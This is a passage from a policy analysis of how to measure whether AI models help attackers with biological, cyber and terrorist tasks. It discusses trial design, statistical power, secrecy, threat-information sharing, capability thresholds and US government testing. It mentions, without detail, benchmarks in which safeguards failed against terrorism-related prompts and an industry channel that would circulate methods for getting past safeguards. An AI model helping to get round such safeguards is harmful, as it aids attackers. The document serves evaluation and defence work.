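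Recovery from error is the measure closest to the learning loop, but it is easy to misread because it can fall when AI helps people succeed sooner. Suppose that 100 people work without AI. Twenty succeed on the first attempt, and 30 of the 80 who fail succeed on the second, so the recovery rate is 38%. In a similar group with AI, good advice at the start lets 40 people succeed on the first attempt, including 20 who would otherwise have succeeded only on the second. Only 10 of the other 60 succeed on the second attempt, so the recovery rate is 17%.

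Fifty people in each group succeeded in the end, and AI let 20 of them finish sooner. AI also seems to have made people much worse at recovering, but the people who fail in one group may differ from those who fail in the other, even though random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start.

One of Romero-Severson and colleagues' suggestions could reduce this problem. They suggest making a task harder by adding an obstacle, such as incomplete materials or mislabelled samples, that people without AI might struggle to diagnose. If everyone faces the same obstacle, evaluators can compare how well people with and without AI deal with it. But a beginner's own failure may have several causes, unlike a planted fault, which has a single cause that the designers already know.

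Higher scores with AI don't necessarily mean that people have become more capable, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines based partly on practice in medicine and economics. Testing participants again without AI would help to show whether they had retained any skill, but no published misuse trial appears to have done this.

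Retained skill matters more for some attackers than for others. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a laptop may never have to work without it. A group that relies on commercial accounts could suddenly lose them and be left with only what its members had learned and written down. A trial that ends when its volunteers leave can't show whether a new member could use those notes.

### How a careful trial can mislead

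Unlike committed attackers, volunteers can quit whenever they like and don't risk prison, and no task can remove these differences. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, notes that incentives may dramatically affect performance. Paying people to succeed could bring their motivation closer to an attacker's, but Paskov and colleagues add that it also tempts people in the comparison group to use AI secretly.

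Cheating in the comparison group can make AI's effect look smaller than it is. Suppose 20% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. If a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the group given AI, the comparison group's success rate rises to 25%, and the measured uplift ratio falls from 2 to 1.6. Search engines that include AI-written answers could have a similar effect even if nobody cheats. Interviewees recommended restricted laptops and an amnesty after the trial so that people could admit to cheating without penalty.

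Participants also know whether they have access to AI, which can affect their effort regardless of how good its advice is. Someone who expects it to help may try harder, and someone without it may give up sooner. Real attackers have expectations too, so whether this effect distorts the result depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

Like METR, the interviewees worried that people are still learning to use AI. One expected a complete novice to gain little from a model, but thought the same person might succeed with it after spending six months learning about AI.

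The advice on small numbers conflicts. Romero-Severson and colleagues would put less weight on statistical significance, while *Principles and Guidelines* would make the test stricter, with a significance level of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 for new claims that AI caused an effect. A trial would then need about 70% more participants to keep the same 80% chance of detecting an effect. For a trial of Active Site's size, that means more than 100 extra people and about $1.3 million in added costs. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends stating clearly what a small trial could and couldn't have detected, which costs nothing.

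Developers may replace a model before a long trial of it is finished. The baseline can also shift if evaluators compare each new model with the previous one. If each model gives 20% uplift over the one before, every step looks modest, but after four steps people do more than twice as well as they did at the start. An interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Comparing every model with a group that uses no AI would avoid it, but people without any AI are becoming hard to find.

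### What secrecy protects and costs

Evaluators withhold details for good reasons. An attacker could learn from a full description of a biological or cyber test which steps are difficult and which of those AI makes easier. Withholding details also helps keep the tasks out of models' training data.

Withholding information about studies makes their results hard to interpret. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies, and the researchers who ran them didn't expect to publish three because of security or commercial concerns. One interviewee complained that companies' published reports often omit whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole project. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether participants had a chance to fail and try again.

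Most of these facts would not help an attacker. A company could publish the number of participants, the hours they had and what the comparison group could use, while keeping the task secret. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees favour tiered access, in which qualified reviewers see more than the public does. That is a reasonable compromise, though the public has to trust whoever chooses the reviewers.

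Zhang would go further and have developers record the attacker they have in mind before testing starts. An independent body would audit the tests and keep a public register, with dangerous details removed. The audits would make it harder for developers to omit inconvenient results. But the system would depend on developers agreeing to take part, and Zhang notes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have largely not described their threat actors publicly.

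### When a cheaper test is enough

A long trial is worth paying for only if its result could change a decision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises evaluators to start by identifying the decision and who will make it. If a company would add the same safeguards whatever a trial found, a benchmark may be enough to choose them, and the money might be better spent testing whether the safeguards work.

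Cheap tests can also be enough to answer a question. AI agents solved all of RAND's cyber challenges for less than $20, so another trial with participants wasn't needed to show that models could complete them. A laboratory trial is probably also unnecessary for a model that fails nearly every basic question, even with follow-ups and several tries.

The harder cases are in between, when a model does well in written tests but nobody knows whether beginners can use its advice. Another written test adds little in these cases. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian MPs in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This is truer of some dangers than others. A trial with enough participants can make it look unlikely that a model greatly helps one kind of user with one kind of task, though it can't rule this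 out for every other user and task.

Evaluators can also make trials cheaper. One interviewee suggested having AI agents try the tasks first, to find any that are broken or ambiguous before people take part. An agent may get stuck for different reasons than a beginner would, so this can improve a trial but not replace it. Another interviewee suggested comparing people who get a new product early with people who get it later. That may work well for studying productivity, but a company rarely learns whether a user who asked about a weapon went on to build one.

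### Learning from real use

An AI company may see the questions that a militant group asks but not what happens when its members act on the answers. An intelligence agency may know about a failed attack without knowing that the attackers used a chatbot. Former members can describe both the chatbot use and its results, as Juelich's interviews showed, but only from memory.

Hersman (2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center to bring such information together in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants officials and company staff with security clearances to share threat information and test models with classified material. Companies would report suspicious patterns, high-risk prompts and replies, and findings about what their models can do. Commenting on Juelich's interviews, Hersman told the Washington Examiner that such evidence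 is imperfect alone but could become "incredibly valuable" when combined with other information.

The centre could make tests more realistic. If reports showed that a group mostly asked about equipment that had stopped working, evaluators could spend less effort on requests for instructions and more on diagnosis. They could also check whether attackers come back after a failure, which model they turn to next and how long they persist, instead of mostly guessing as they do now.

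Hersman would exclude identifiable user logs to protect privacy. Without a way to link conversations, analysts couldn't tell one person who failed and returned ten times from eleven people who each asked once. Giving each account a pseudonym would help, but it would reduce privacy somewhat, and a careful group would use several accounts. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computer would leave no company records.

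The law can also discourage companies from sharing what they find. Hersman writes that a company that shares findings relevant to weapons may breach export-control rules, so silence is safer. She adds that competitors who pool information may violate antitrust law. She wants legal protection for companies that share in good faith, and a barrier to stop regulators and police from using the information to punish them. Companies would probably share more with these protections, but the police might be unable to act on a report that described a crime, so the barrier would need carefully drafted exceptions.

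*Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) suggests a different channel, run through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry coalition. It would circulate signs of terrorist misuse, including the methods people use to get past safeguards. More companies could join it than could join a system that depends on US security clearances, but they would see less of what intelligence agencies know.

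### The gap around conventional terrorism

Hersman would have the centre start with biological risks. Juelich's interviewees mostly described much more ordinary uses, such as planning attacks and repairing equipment. Heath argues that developers' safety frameworks have a similar gap. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ban terrorist use of their products, but none of their main risk frameworks treats terrorism as a separate category. OpenAI's framework mentions terrorists only as people who might use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

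Government policies mostly follow the same pattern. Heath notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but not terrorism. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, the American government's agreements with the major developers on testing models before release cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A bill in Congress would require an assessment of terrorists' use of AI every year for six years, but it wouldn't require developers to test anything.

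Brobst, writing in Breaking Defense, wants companies to weigh the probability of an attack as well as its size. Suppose AI creates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a million people, and also adds two deaths to each of 50 ordinary attacks a year. Both effects add 100 expected deaths a year. A company could still reasonably worry more about the larger attack, because it couldn't wait for one to happen before improving its safeguards. It could then give ordinary attacks less attention, but this wouldn't justify leaving them out of its evaluations.

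Small improvements are hard to measure. A trial would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 55%. Only three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had more than 1,000 participants in total. A militant group that carries out many attacks could benefit from an improvement too small for any affordable trial to detect, so evidence from real use may be more important here than in biology.

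Existing tests that cover terrorism mostly use written requests. Heath found two academic tests that preceded Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark. A 2024 test from West Point analysed 2,250 requests on five platforms, and XGuard used 3,840 prompts on topics such as recruitment and tactics. Safeguards failed fairly often in both, but neither test tracked what anyone did after receiving a reply.

### From a result to a decision

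Many developers have published policies that promise stronger safeguards or a restricted release if tests show that a model has passed a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability. Gekker and colleagues say that a threshold should be reasonably easy to measure, should correspond closely to the threat model, and should let experts agree on whether a model has passed it. They want any debate about where to set the threshold to happen before the test.

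Current thresholds often fall short of this. *Principles and Guidelines* criticizes many of them for referring to increases in human abilities without specifying whether the people in the comparison already have AI. If those people already have an older model, a new one might add little to their abilities and so stay below the threshold, even if both models are dangerous.

Even with a clear threshold, a company may not know whether to act. Suppose it promises to act if a model doubles beginners' success. Active Site's trial could neither confirm nor rule out a doubling. The policy must therefore specify whether the company adds safeguards until it can rule out the danger, or waits to add them until it can show that the danger exists. Anthropic faced this problem in February 2026, when it said it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes.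 Zhang reports that Anthropic warned clear answers might soon be "difficult or impossible".

The US government has created its own threshold. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners.

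The order rules out a mandatory licence, but the government has used other powers. According to Hersman, ten days after the order the government forced Anthropic to take down two models over a disputed weakness in their safeguards, and the models returned at the end of the month. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

Thirty days is long enough to run AI agents on simulated networks many times, since each run takes hours or days. It is too short for a trial like Active Site's, even if the participants were ready on the first day. The benchmarking also covers only cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't detect a model that helped people in a laboratory or a workshop.

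Outsiders can't tell whether the classified tests include active defenders or measure how well a model recovers from mistakes. The White House met its deadline for the framework but wouldn't disclose what was in it or who had seen it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still unpublished, and Conner wrote the same in October. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but it is harder to see why the government can't publish the general rules.

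The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and experienced staff, assess the tests, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on AI companies for money, so they would have little reason to favour a developer. They would be less independent of the NSA, because they work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA.
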